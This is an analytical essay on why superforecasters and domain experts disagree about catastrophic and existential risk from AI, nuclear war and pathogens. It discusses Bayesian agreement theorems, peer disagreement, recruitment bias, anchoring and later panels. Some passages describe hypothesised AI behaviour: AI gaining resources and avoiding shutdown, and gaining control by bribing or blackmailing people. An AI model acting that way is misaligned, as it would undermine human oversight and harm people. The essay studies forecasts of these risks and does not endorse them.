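Nine of the thirteen interview questions in the comparison were more informative than every question from the platforms. Among questions with deadlines by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. Among those with deadlines from 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

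These questions were more informative than the usual ones, but they still left most of the uncertainty. The best, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and people failing to respond effectively, provided 6.3% of the information that an oracle would. The next best, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would take away important freedoms from many people in some country by 2030, for example by preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The best question from the platforms provided 0.28%.

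The study also measured what would change superforecasters' minds, but not what would bring them closer to experts. Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm. Experts also valued these questions, but were more interested than superforecasters in whether researchers had learned to align AI with human goals. McCaslin and colleagues caution that this comparison involves very few people, although the 2023 project found a similar difference. Better questions may therefore inform both groups without bringing them into agreement.

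### Do they agree about the long run?

The sceptics in the 2023 project were not confident that advanced AI would turn out well. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, and the concerned group's was 88%. One participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes and longer periods, and the gap between the groups then looked very different.

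| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 32 |
| Any of several bad outcomes from AI by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 4.6 |
| Any of those outcomes within a thousand years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

The "bad outcomes" were extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale. The concerned group expected nearly all of the danger before 2100, with only a 3% chance of such an outcome in the following century and 1% in the rest of the thousand years. The sceptics gave 12% and 20% for those two periods. (Their medians for the three periods add up to nearly 40%, although their median for the whole thousand years was 30%. Medians need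 not add up.)

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that both groups were concerned about AI but strongly disagreed about when it would become dangerous. Timing is only part of the explanation, because most of the fall in the ratio between the groups' estimates comes from adding less extreme outcomes, which reduces it from 167 to 4.6. Extending the period to a thousand years then reduces it to 1.3. The sceptics could imagine AI doing great harm this century, but they did not expect it to end humanity or destroy civilisation for good. In percentage points, however, the gap widens with the less extreme outcomes and narrows only over the longer period.

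In relative terms, the groups disagreed most about AI causing extinction without human misuse. Concerned participants gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would do so by accident. The sceptics gave 0.02% and 0.01%. The groups were closer on extinction through human misuse of AI, with the concerned group at 0.5% and the sceptics at 0.03%. But the sceptics gave a 4% chance that misuse would cause a large fall in well-being, while the concerned group gave 2%.

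Participants also gave the year by which they expected AI to have replaced humans as the main force shaping the future and to have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median date was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

The sceptics expected powerful AI by 2100 but thought it would take another 350 years to displace humans. Some argued that people would remain essential for many important tasks, even if AI could do 95% of mental work. Others thought that AI would need physical skills to gain control of resources, and that these would develop more slowly than mental skills. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of cost, a collective decision or some other reason. The concerned group put this chance at 4%.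 Its members replied that AI could act through computer systems, or by bribing or blackmailing people, without waiting for robots. They also expected human-level AI to speed up further AI research.

The two dates do not measure danger directly, because some participants did not think that displacement would necessarily be bad. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary also asked whether displacement would include people choosing to follow AI advisers that served their interests. But the 405-year gap between the dates suggests that the groups had very different ideas of what "powerful AI" would be able to do.

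### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed disagreements that went beyond AI. Both sides said that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that a species which had survived for hundreds of thousands of years would die out within decades. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would survive alongside something much more intelligent, and pointed out that large mammals had disappeared from most continents after humans arrived.

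One concerned participant described the sceptics' approach as "default-success" and the concerned group's as "default-failure". Suppose extinction requires four things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance even after the others have happened. The risk is then 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If survival instead requires four things to go right, with the same probabilities, the chance of survival is about 6% and the risk is about 94%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so a forecaster has to choose between them by judging what will happen if nobody does anything special. Detailed knowledge of current AI systems is not enough to make that judgement.

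The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Sceptics thought the world was too complicated for long theoretical arguments to predict, that technology usually spreads slowly, and that people would respond to danger as it appeared. They would not worry much more until they saw AI systems behave dangerously. Concerned participants thought past cases were a poor guide to something so new, and gave more weight to theory. One theory is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would adopt some of the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics accepted that this could happen but saw little evidence that it would.

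This account of the disagreement is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from what participants said and did not measure anyone's worldview. They cannot say why people prefer one way of reasoning to another. They noticed that the sceptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. The study had 22 participants and no personality tests, so these are only suggestions for further research.

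Other evidence suggests something similar. For example, XPT participants' forecasts for AI, nuclear war and pathogens were correlated. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about discussions of AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts people's arguments into claims about definitions, facts, causes and morals. It attributes their differences over existential risk to their beliefs about causes. Participants in FRI's project likewise often accepted that an event might happen but disagreed about what it would lead to.

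Such differences are hard to resolve by discussion when neither side trusts the other's judgment. Someone who thinks a group reasons badly today has little reason to follow it if it changes its mind in 2030. In eight weeks of argument, the participants also learned very little about how AI would develop, because they could not yet observe it.

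## Should rational people have converged?

Under certain conditions, two people who reason correctly and know each other's probabilities must agree. For this reason, Karger and colleagues write that the XPT's result would be puzzling if its participants were Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for every possibility, called a prior, and uses the rules of probability to revise it as evidence comes in, producing a posterior.

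### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence.

A fact is common knowledge between two people when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their probabilities, and trust each other, make those probabilities common knowledge.

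To prove this, suppose Nina and Omar start with the same prior, and the probability each now gives an event is common knowledge between them. Nina's is 30%. Her evidence sorts the situations consistent with their common knowledge into groups, and she would say 30% whichever group she was in. The event's probability across all these situations is an average over the groups, so it is also 30%. Omar's probability must equal this overall probability by the same argument, and the overall probability is the same for both of them because they share a prior. So Omar's probability is 30% too.

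Rational people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as an example of Aumann's shows. Suppose a hidden number is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and a disaster will happen if it is 1 or 4. Nina learns only whether the number is in the lower or upper half. Omar learns only whether it is 4. If the number is 1, Nina knows it is 1 or 2 and gives the disaster a probability of 1/2, while Omar knows it is 1, 2 or 3 and gives it a probability of 1/3.

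Nina and Omar can each work out the other's probability. Omar knows that Nina's is 1/2, because it would be 1/2 whatever the number was, and Nina knows that Omar's is 1/3, because she can tell he has ruled out 4. But Omar thinks the number might be 3, and in that case Nina would not know whether his probability was 1/3 or he was certain of disaster. Their probabilities are therefore not common knowledge, so they can go on disagreeing.

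### Agreement by exchanging numbers

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that rational people who share a prior can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their probabilities and revising them after each announcement. This holds if there are only finitely many things each person might have learned.

Nina says 1/2, which tells Omar nothing. Omar says 1/3, which makes it common knowledge that the number is not 4. Nina already knew that, so she says 1/2 again. If the number were 3, she would now know it and say zero, so Omar rules out 3 and changes his estimate to 1/2.

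Nina helped Omar by repeating herself. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis can construct cases in which two people repeat the same conflicting numbers for any number of rounds before agreeing. Their later paper, *Rational Dialogues* (2023), argues that any finite conversation, however crazy it sounds, is rational in some context. Four months without much movement therefore doesn't prove that anyone in the XPT was irrational. But such a deadlock would be a far-fetched explanation of the XPT, because long ones are special cases. In the 1982 model, people almost always agree after one step, on the probability they would have reached by sharing all their evidence.

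In this process, each person treats the other's number as a clue to what the other has seen, as a review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the online forum LessWrong explains. This is very different from haggling. Two people who start at 5% and 15% and meet at 10% may only be compromising.

Real people also find it hard to work backwards from a number to the evidence behind it. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start out thinking every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. If one then sees a single toss land heads and the other sees three heads and one tail, both will give the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, each may reasonably give more weight to their own. Readers can't tell from a forecast of 6% for human extinction whether the forecaster spent ten years on the subject or ten minutes. XPT participants could at least read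 one another's rationales, which should have made agreement easier than in the theorem.

### Which conditions did the tournament lack?

As far as anyone can tell, the participants had no common prior. In these theorems, a prior covers far more than a starting guess about extinction. *The Complexity of Agreement* points out that two people with a common prior would have to agree on the probability of every way of reading an ambiguous sentence and every way of weighing evidence. In FRI's 2023 follow-up, the concerned participants trusted long theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did, so the two groups differed in how they weighed evidence.

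Some theorists reply that rational people should have the same prior. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. On this view, anything that made two people's priors differ, such as their friends or their choice of career, is information they could discuss. *The Complexity of Agreement* describes a thought experiment that goes back to before the earliest such influence, when the two people would have had the same prior. But nobody can do this in practice. A superforecaster can't list every experience that led them to distrust predictions of doom, let alone work out what they would believe without those experiences.

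Participants also lacked common knowledge of one another's probabilities because some of them hardly took part in the discussions, although they could see many of one another's forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that when strong believers in AI risk predicted other people's long-range forecasts of it, they guessed too high, so at that point they did not even know the others' probabilities.

The theorem also assumes that each person believes the other reasons correctly. Aumann recognised that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic bias. Someone who thinks AI researchers exaggerate the importance of their field will attribute part of a researcher's 20% forecast to that bias.

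If the conditions had held, everyone in the XPT should have ended with the same forecast. Superforecasters failed to converge with one another as well as with the experts, and their own forecasts of the risk of human extinction from AI differed by many orders of magnitude.

### How shared evidence can widen a gap

People with different priors may never agree, even if they accept the same evidence and interpret it in the same way. In odds, the rule for revising a probability is

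new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it were not.

Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned expert puts it at 20%, close to the final medians in the 2023 follow-up. Both learn of a worrying experiment, and both think its result is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. The sceptic's odds rise from about 0.001 to 0.003, which is a probability of 0.3%. The expert's rise from 0.25 to 0.75, which is 43%. The expert's odds are still 250 times the sceptic's, but the gap between their probabilities has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 43.

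The table shows what happens if more evidence of the same strength arrives, with each result independent of the others.

| Number of results | Sceptic | Concerned expert | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% | 19.9 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 42.9% | 42.6 |
| 2 | 0.9% | 69.2% | 68.3 |
| 4 | 7.5% | 95.3% | 87.8 |
| 6 | 42.2% | 99.5% | 57.3 |
| 8 | 86.8% | 99.9% | 13.2 |
| 10 | 98.3% | 99.99% | 1.7 |

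After four results, the two people's estimates are much further apart in percentage points than at the start, though both have responded correctly every time. After ten, they nearly agree. Reassuring evidence would narrow the gap in percentage points at once. A result three times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is would lower the expert's estimate to 7.7% and the sceptic's to 0.03%. The ratio of their odds would again stay the same.

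Different priors can therefore explain a lasting gap without anyone being stubborn or careless. They don't fully explain the 2023 follow-up, where the sceptics' median rose slightly while the concerned group's fell. People who agree on what the evidence means should move in the same direction, but participants often also disagreed about what it meant.

Large amounts of strong evidence can bring people with different priors to agree. *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) describes this as a main purpose of science. Cotra argues that people will never agree on subtle questions of priors, but can agree on where the very large likelihood ratios are. This can be slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, probably about 80 years before scientists reached a consensus. Cotra is very worried about AI and thinks that waiting for such strong evidence could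 be fatal in this case, but also sees a chance of reaching a consensus in time, because rapid progress gives researchers so much to test. XPT participants had no comparable evidence about extinction. A sceptic at 0.1% would need a combined likelihood ratio of about 250 to reach 20%, and most superforecasters found no argument in the team wikis that came close to justifying such a large update.

### Disagreement between equals

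Philosophers have also asked whether you should change your mind just because someone you consider as good a judge as yourself has seen the same evidence and reached a different conclusion. This related question doesn't depend on common priors.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that you should give the other person's view the same weight as your own. In his example, two friends watch a close horse race, and one is confident that horse A won while the other is equally confident that horse B did. If each could reasonably remain 70% sure of being right, then after many such disagreements, without ever checking a result, each could conclude that they had been right far more often than their friend and must be the better judge. Elga considers this absurd, since neither has learned anything except that they disagree.

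Elga's argument does not settle what probability the two should agree on. Elga notes that giving two people's views equal weight does not always mean averaging their probabilities. The average of 0.1% and 20% is about 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 1.6%.

The philosopher David Christensen, whose work Elga draws on, argues that you should judge who is more likely to be mistaken without relying on the reasoning in dispute. A superforecaster can't dismiss an expert as unreliable merely because the expert thinks AI may kill everyone. Christensen also considers two friends who calculate each person's share of a modest restaurant bill. One gets $28 and the other gets $280. The friend who got $28 can surely be more confident. Elga agrees, because before doing the sum, that friend would have expected to be right whenever the other's answer looked absurd.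 But if the other friend found $28 equally absurd, and each had sometimes been right in past disputes of this kind, neither would have reason to be more confident. In the 2023 follow-up, each side thought the other was making the extraordinary claim, so neither could rely on that impression alone.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that Elga's view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. One person says 20%, and the other misreads the evidence and says 80%. If they give each other equal weight, both move to 50%. Kelly thinks the person who read the evidence correctly should move less than the other. Or suppose the evidence supports 30%, but two people misread it and say 70% and 90%. On the equal weight view, they should settle on 80%, which would then be a reasonable belief even though both misread the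 evidence.

Kelly thinks people should take each other's opinions into account. A mathematician who has found a valid proof should become less confident if one colleague after another examines it and calls it unsound. The colleagues are wrong, but the mathematician can't be certain of that, because any mathematician can make mistakes. Reasonable beliefs depend on both the original evidence and what other people concluded from it. As more people independently give their opinions, those opinions count for more, until they almost entirely outweigh the original evidence.

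The participants' judgments were not independent, since many people within each group had similar backgrounds and habits of thought. Eighty people who share an outlook provide much less evidence than 80 who reached the same answer separately, so Kelly's view may not require nearly as much movement as Elga's, even with 169 participants.

Both sides could also be reasonable without changing their estimates at all. Kelly argues that the equal weight view depends on there being exactly one rational level of confidence for any body of evidence. In Bayesian terms, this requires a single rational prior, an idea that even strict Bayesians usually reject. If several priors are reasonable, someone who is 70% confident in a claim may disagree with someone slightly less confident, and neither has to change their view. Kelly uses this argument for small differences. It is much harder to believe that the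 same evidence makes both 0.1% and 20% reasonable, though nobody has ruled this out on a subject with so little direct evidence.

### Were the two groups equals?

Elga counts two people as equals on a question if, before considering it, they would expect each to be equally likely to be wrong if they disagreed, so equals can have different strengths. Kelly (2006) also requires equal exposure to the relevant evidence and arguments. Superforecasters and AI experts did not meet that requirement when the tournament began, and four months of comments probably did not make up for years of specialist work.

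The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on questions resolved by mid-2025. This is some reason to treat the groups as equals on short-run forecasts. It is weaker evidence about their forecasts for 2100, where one group might have an advantage that doesn't appear over three years.

To decide whether a forecasting record or specialist knowledge matters more for predicting extinction, people have to take a position on part of the dispute. Those who think advanced AI will resemble earlier technologies will value a good record with base rates, while those who think it will be unlike anything before will put more trust in people who understand how it works. Elga describes the same difficulty using the example of two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Ann thinks Beth is also wrong about souls, rights and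 the treatment of dying infants, so she does not expect Beth to be right about abortion. If Ann sets all these opinions aside, she has no clear basis for judging Beth.

The disagreement about AI looks similar in part. In the 2023 follow-up, both groups said they would learn a great deal if people like themselves changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this was probably more because participants would expect people whose reasoning they trusted to have found surprising new information than because they wanted to conform. By Elga's reasoning, it can be sensible to rely most on people who agree with you about related matters, but relying on them also lets each group go on ignoring the other.

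But superforecasters and experts had more common ground than Ann and Beth. They gave similar answers to many short-run questions and accepted many of the same facts about current AI systems. Elga thinks people with that much common ground should give each other's views significant weight, and that most people defer to others far less than they should. By that standard, both groups changed their forecasts too little, unless their first forecasts already allowed for the disagreement, as some may have. An AI safety researcher in 2022 would already have known that most people were less worried, and a well-read superforecaster would have known that some researchers feared extinction, so hearing it again would have given them little reason to change their forecasts.

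### Looking for confirmation when nobody will check

Karger and colleagues suggest that participants were boundedly rational, meaning they reasoned with limited time, attention and ability. Such people may look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. A bad forecast about 2100 probably won't damage someone's reputation the way a bad forecast about next year can.

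Two findings fit this explanation. Strong believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

The first finding could arise without anyone becoming more biased about more distant dates. Someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Even if the risk is the same every year, small differences add up over time. Suppose one person thinks the annual risk is 0.25% and another thinks it is 0.005%. Over two years their forecasts are 0.5% and 0.01%, about half a percentage point apart. Over 78 years they are about 18% and 0.4%, more than 17 points apart.

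The XPT's medians also give the feedback explanation little support. If distant dates generally made experts exaggerate, nuclear experts' forecasts should have risen relative to superforecasters' as the date moved from 2030 to 2100. They did not do so for nuclear catastrophe, and the ratio between the groups' forecasts fell for AI catastrophe. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because group medians may not reflect the strongest believers' forecasts, and even 2030 was eight years away.

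The second finding is harder to explain away, but it too could arise without anyone searching for confirming evidence. People who think the evidence points to a high risk will expect other careful people to agree. FRI's own argument for reciprocal scoring relied on this. So honest believers in a high risk would overestimate other people's forecasts, and honest sceptics would underestimate them. The mistake is more revealing if believers kept making it after seeing the others' forecasts, because they then had direct evidence that most people did not share their view.

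If people look for confirmation when they expect no feedback, sceptics should do it too. A forecast of 0.1% by 2100 is as unlikely to embarrass the forecaster as a forecast of 20%, and perhaps less likely to. Every year without a catastrophe seems to support the lower forecast, and if extinction happened, nobody would be alive to correct it. Superforecasters have also earned their reputations partly by expecting things to change slowly, which works well on most short-run questions. They may keep doing this on a subject where it would fail, without ever receiving a bad score.

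The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested to Aumann in the 1970s that people may disregard information because it is unpleasant, as well as because it conflicts with what they already believe. Sceptics might therefore disregard information about human extinction partly because they find the prospect unpleasant. But many of the sceptics in the 2023 follow-up regarded their own forecasts as worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", which suggests that at least some of them were not avoiding the subject.

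The two findings that Karger and colleagues cite concern only people who strongly believed in AI risk, so they can't show which side was more biased. A fairer test would check whether strong sceptics underestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Researchers could also tell a random half of the participants that, within a year, independent reviewers would publicly grade their reasoning about 2100. If the prospect of criticism made extreme forecasts on both sides more moderate, that would be much better evidence that the lack of feedback had kept the two sides from converging.

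## Is the gap a product of who was asked, and how?

The experts and superforecasters in the XPT may have differed before either group saw any evidence, because FRI recruited them from different places. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and many have concluded that reducing existential risk is one of the best ways. The tournament report, as quoted in comments on FRI's announcement, says that its sample "drew heavily" on this community and that its experts may not represent their fields.

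### Who volunteered

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for AI. Twenty-nine AI experts forecast the risk of extinction by 2100, and 42% of them would be 12 people. If those 12 gave the highest forecasts, removing them would make the group's median the ninth-lowest of the original forecasts instead of the fifteenth-lowest. Apart from two very low answers, the forecasts were spread fairly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, so the ninth-lowest would be about 0.5%. The experts' median would therefore fall from 3% almost to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

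That case is extreme, because it assumes that every attendee was more worried than every other expert. If eight of the 12 were in the upper half of the group and four in the lower half, removing them would lower the median only to a little over 1%, still about three times the superforecasters' figure. The 42% share of attendees is for experts of every kind, and the share among AI experts may differ. Recruitment could therefore explain anything from almost none of the gap on AI to most of it. The uncertainty is greater for pathogens, because only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey.

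There are good reasons to include effective altruists. Few universities or governments employ anyone to study human extinction, so a panel without them would lose many of the people who have studied it longest. Some may also have joined the movement because they already found the arguments about extinction convincing, in which case their views led them to attend meetups, rather than the reverse. These reasons are stronger for the generalists on long-run risks than for the AI and biorisk specialists, because most machine-learning researchers and virologists have no connection with the movement.

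The nuclear forecasts suggest that the experts were not simply repeating the views of the effective altruist community. Toby Ord, whose estimates are well known in that community, puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1% over a century. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that the XPT's nuclear experts gave extinction alone, a narrower outcome, a probability more than five times as high.

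Volunteering may also have selected for personality. Another reader argued that joining a forecasting tournament fit how superforecasters already saw themselves, but was a strange thing for a busy academic to agree to. The experts who agreed may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that humanity could die out this century. The reader suggested inviting a third group of equally busy academics from unrelated fields. If those who accepted also gave high forecasts, that would suggest that the experts' forecasts were high partly because the people willing to spend weeks debating extinction tend to give high forecasts, whatever their expertise.

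The choice of forecasters matters too. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming no other kind of catastrophe happened first. A takeover might not kill anyone, so this figure is not directly comparable with the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% for AI catastrophe. But it shows that skilled forecasters do not always give low estimates. The reader who pointed out Samotsvety's record and its higher estimates of AI risk also warned that community ties confound the comparison, so Samotsvety, like the XPT's experts, is not a neutral sample.

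### Do the less worried know less about the arguments?

People who work on AI vary greatly in how well they know the arguments for worrying about it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience of machine learning, most of them academics. Participants rated their familiarity with four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, and said how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. The least concerned participants were the least familiar with the safety concepts.

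Many participants knew little about the field's basic ideas. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had heard only the name, and the same was true of 63% for instrumental convergence. Participants also rated their agreement, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), with the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

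The correlation may mean that researchers would worry more if they knew the arguments, or that people who already suspect AI is dangerous go looking for papers on it. Safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, but they were bound to know their own field's vocabulary and may account for much of the correlation. Some other participants may have known the idea behind instrumental convergence without knowing its name. Participants who didn't know the terms weren't all indifferent to the risks, since 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

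The sceptics in FRI's 2023 follow-up learned the arguments and still barely changed their forecasts, which is evidence against the first interpretation. But FRI chose them partly for their low forecasts, so they may have been harder to persuade than a typical engineer who has never read about the subject.

Field's survey also has recruitment problems. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people who received it replied, and most of its safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge to which Field also belonged. But a high estimate of AI risk does not depend on recruiting effective altruists. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts surveyed authors from machine-learning conferences. Their median estimate was a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI systems reached human level. That is higher than the XPT specialists' 3%, though it is conditional on such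 systems existing and has no 2100 deadline. The response rate was 17%, so worried researchers may be overrepresented in this survey too.

### Anchoring

People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) showed XPT participants seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant, who put extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had been reluctant to go above the best-known high estimates, of around 10%. In a separate survey, FRI found that the public's answers also depended on how the question was asked. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 when answering in percentages. When FRI asked for odds in the form "1 in 1,000" and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell to 1 in 15 million or 1 in 30 million (accounts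 of the result differ), roughly a million times lower. FRI changed the format and the examples together, so it is unclear which mattered more. It also did not run this test on superforecasters or experts. An FRI employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change the estimates by a factor of a thousand. Anchoring is a better reason to doubt the level of both groups' forecasts than the gap between them. Both groups saw the same earlier estimates, so a pull towards 5% would have brought them closer together unless one group was much more susceptible to it.

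### Nuclear experts outside the tournament

FRI has since asked other people similar questions. With the Open Nuclear Network, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risk, it surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median estimate was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%.

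This panel had about eight times as many nuclear experts as the XPT, but the gap did not shrink. The experts' forecast was five times the superforecasters', compared with about twice in the XPT for a nuclear catastrophe by 2050. The small XPT sample therefore does not seem to have created the disagreement about nuclear war. But a partner that works to reduce nuclear risk may know more experts who think the risk is high. Any recruiter faces a similar problem, because people who think a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it.

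The two superforecaster panels' forecasts are hard to reconcile. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050. The later panel gave a lower probability to 10 million deaths by 2045. Any war that killed 800 million people would also pass the lower threshold, so both forecasts could be right only if nearly half of the XPT's figure came from the five years after 2045. The panels had different members, and the XPT's answered in the first months of the war in Ukraine. Some forecasters may also have paid little attention to the size of the death toll. The two probabilities differed by a factor of almost two, even before allowing for the later panel's easier threshold. That is about as large as the XPT's gap between superforecasters and experts on nuclear catastrophe.

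### A larger panel on epidemics

In 2025, FRI asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about human-caused epidemics, both accidental and deliberate. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of such an epidemic killing 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI systems gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test.

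These experts seem to have been less alarmed than the much smaller group in the XPT. If the annual risk stayed at 0.3% for 78 years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be

1 − 0.997⁷⁸ ≈ 21%

The XPT's biorisk experts gave half that probability, 10.25%, to an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100. That death toll is about 800 times the later study's threshold. Someone who accepted both figures would have to believe that, if any such epidemic met the lower threshold by 2100, there was about an even chance of one killing more than 1% of humanity. The comparison is loose, because the XPT's experts may have expected the annual risk to rise later in the century. At 1.5% a year, the chance of an epidemic meeting the lower threshold over 78 years would be about 69%.

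The study also shows how much an expert's forecast can depend on the assumptions in the question. The experts' median risk estimate was five times as high when they assumed more capable AI. In a further scenario, AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the risk would return close to the baseline if developers kept the most capable models proprietary and made their safeguards harder to evade, and if companies that sell synthetic genetic material also had to screen customers and orders. Two experts who agree about the biology could therefore give very different forecasts if only one expects these measures.

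### A broader panel on AI

For AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a better check on the XPT's recruitment. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. In May and June 2026, FRI asked the panel how likely an AI-caused catastrophe was, using the XPT's threshold. The experts' median forecast was 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

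The XPT's AI experts had given 12% by 2100 and its superforecasters 2.13%. On a logarithmic scale, 5% is almost exactly halfway between the two. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, LEAP's experts gave 10%, compared with 20% from the XPT's experts and 9% from its superforecasters.

The most natural explanation is that FRI recruited a broader and less worried set of experts for LEAP. AI progressed quickly between the two surveys, which should have raised forecasts if it had any effect. But the LEAP panel includes economists and policy researchers, while the XPT's 12% came only from AI specialists. Some of the difference may therefore be due to specialization rather than effective altruism.

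LEAP does not show that half of the gap has disappeared, because superforecasters may also have changed their minds since 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey gives the experts' medians for catastrophe but not the superforecasters'. It gives both groups' medians for a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters put the chance of this at 70%, experts at 62% and the public at 35%. The median forecast among both experts and superforecasters was that such a disaster, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035.

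So superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about a disaster on this scale. This is evidence against the idea that superforecasters dismiss every unfamiliar danger from AI, and it fits the XPT's pattern of larger disagreements about larger death tolls. The public was far less worried than both groups, although in 2022 it gave higher probabilities than either group for nuclear catastrophe and nuclear extinction. The questions differ in subject and date, but someone who distinguished carefully between 50 deaths and the end of humanity would be unlikely to give this combination of answers.

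Studies also use the word "catastrophic" for very different events. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* reports the views of 272 international experts, collected in late 2025 over three rounds of questions. They thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes within five years. LEAP's experts gave an AI catastrophe only a 0.3% chance by 2030. Much of this difference comes from the threshold. The first study counted any outcome with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", so an expensive failure of computer systems could qualify without killing anyone.

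Even the organisers can misstate what a question asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction after readers objected to its account of one question. That question had asked panel members to predict how other people would judge AI progress, so their answers were forecasts of opinion.

### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began publishing forecasts by AI models on a dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that AIRO uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on an index of general AI capabilities, with no more than one from each model family. At launch, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. AIRO publishes the median of their four forecasts.

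| Catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | LEAP experts, May to June 2026 | AI models, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
| Any cause, by 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Any cause, by 2100 | 10% | 19% |

The models gave higher estimates of risk than LEAP's experts on every question in the table. Their forecasts for 2100 are very close to those of the XPT's experts, who in 2022 gave 12% for AI and 20% for all causes. Someone might take this as support for the XPT's experts from a third kind of forecaster, one that doesn't belong to any social circle.

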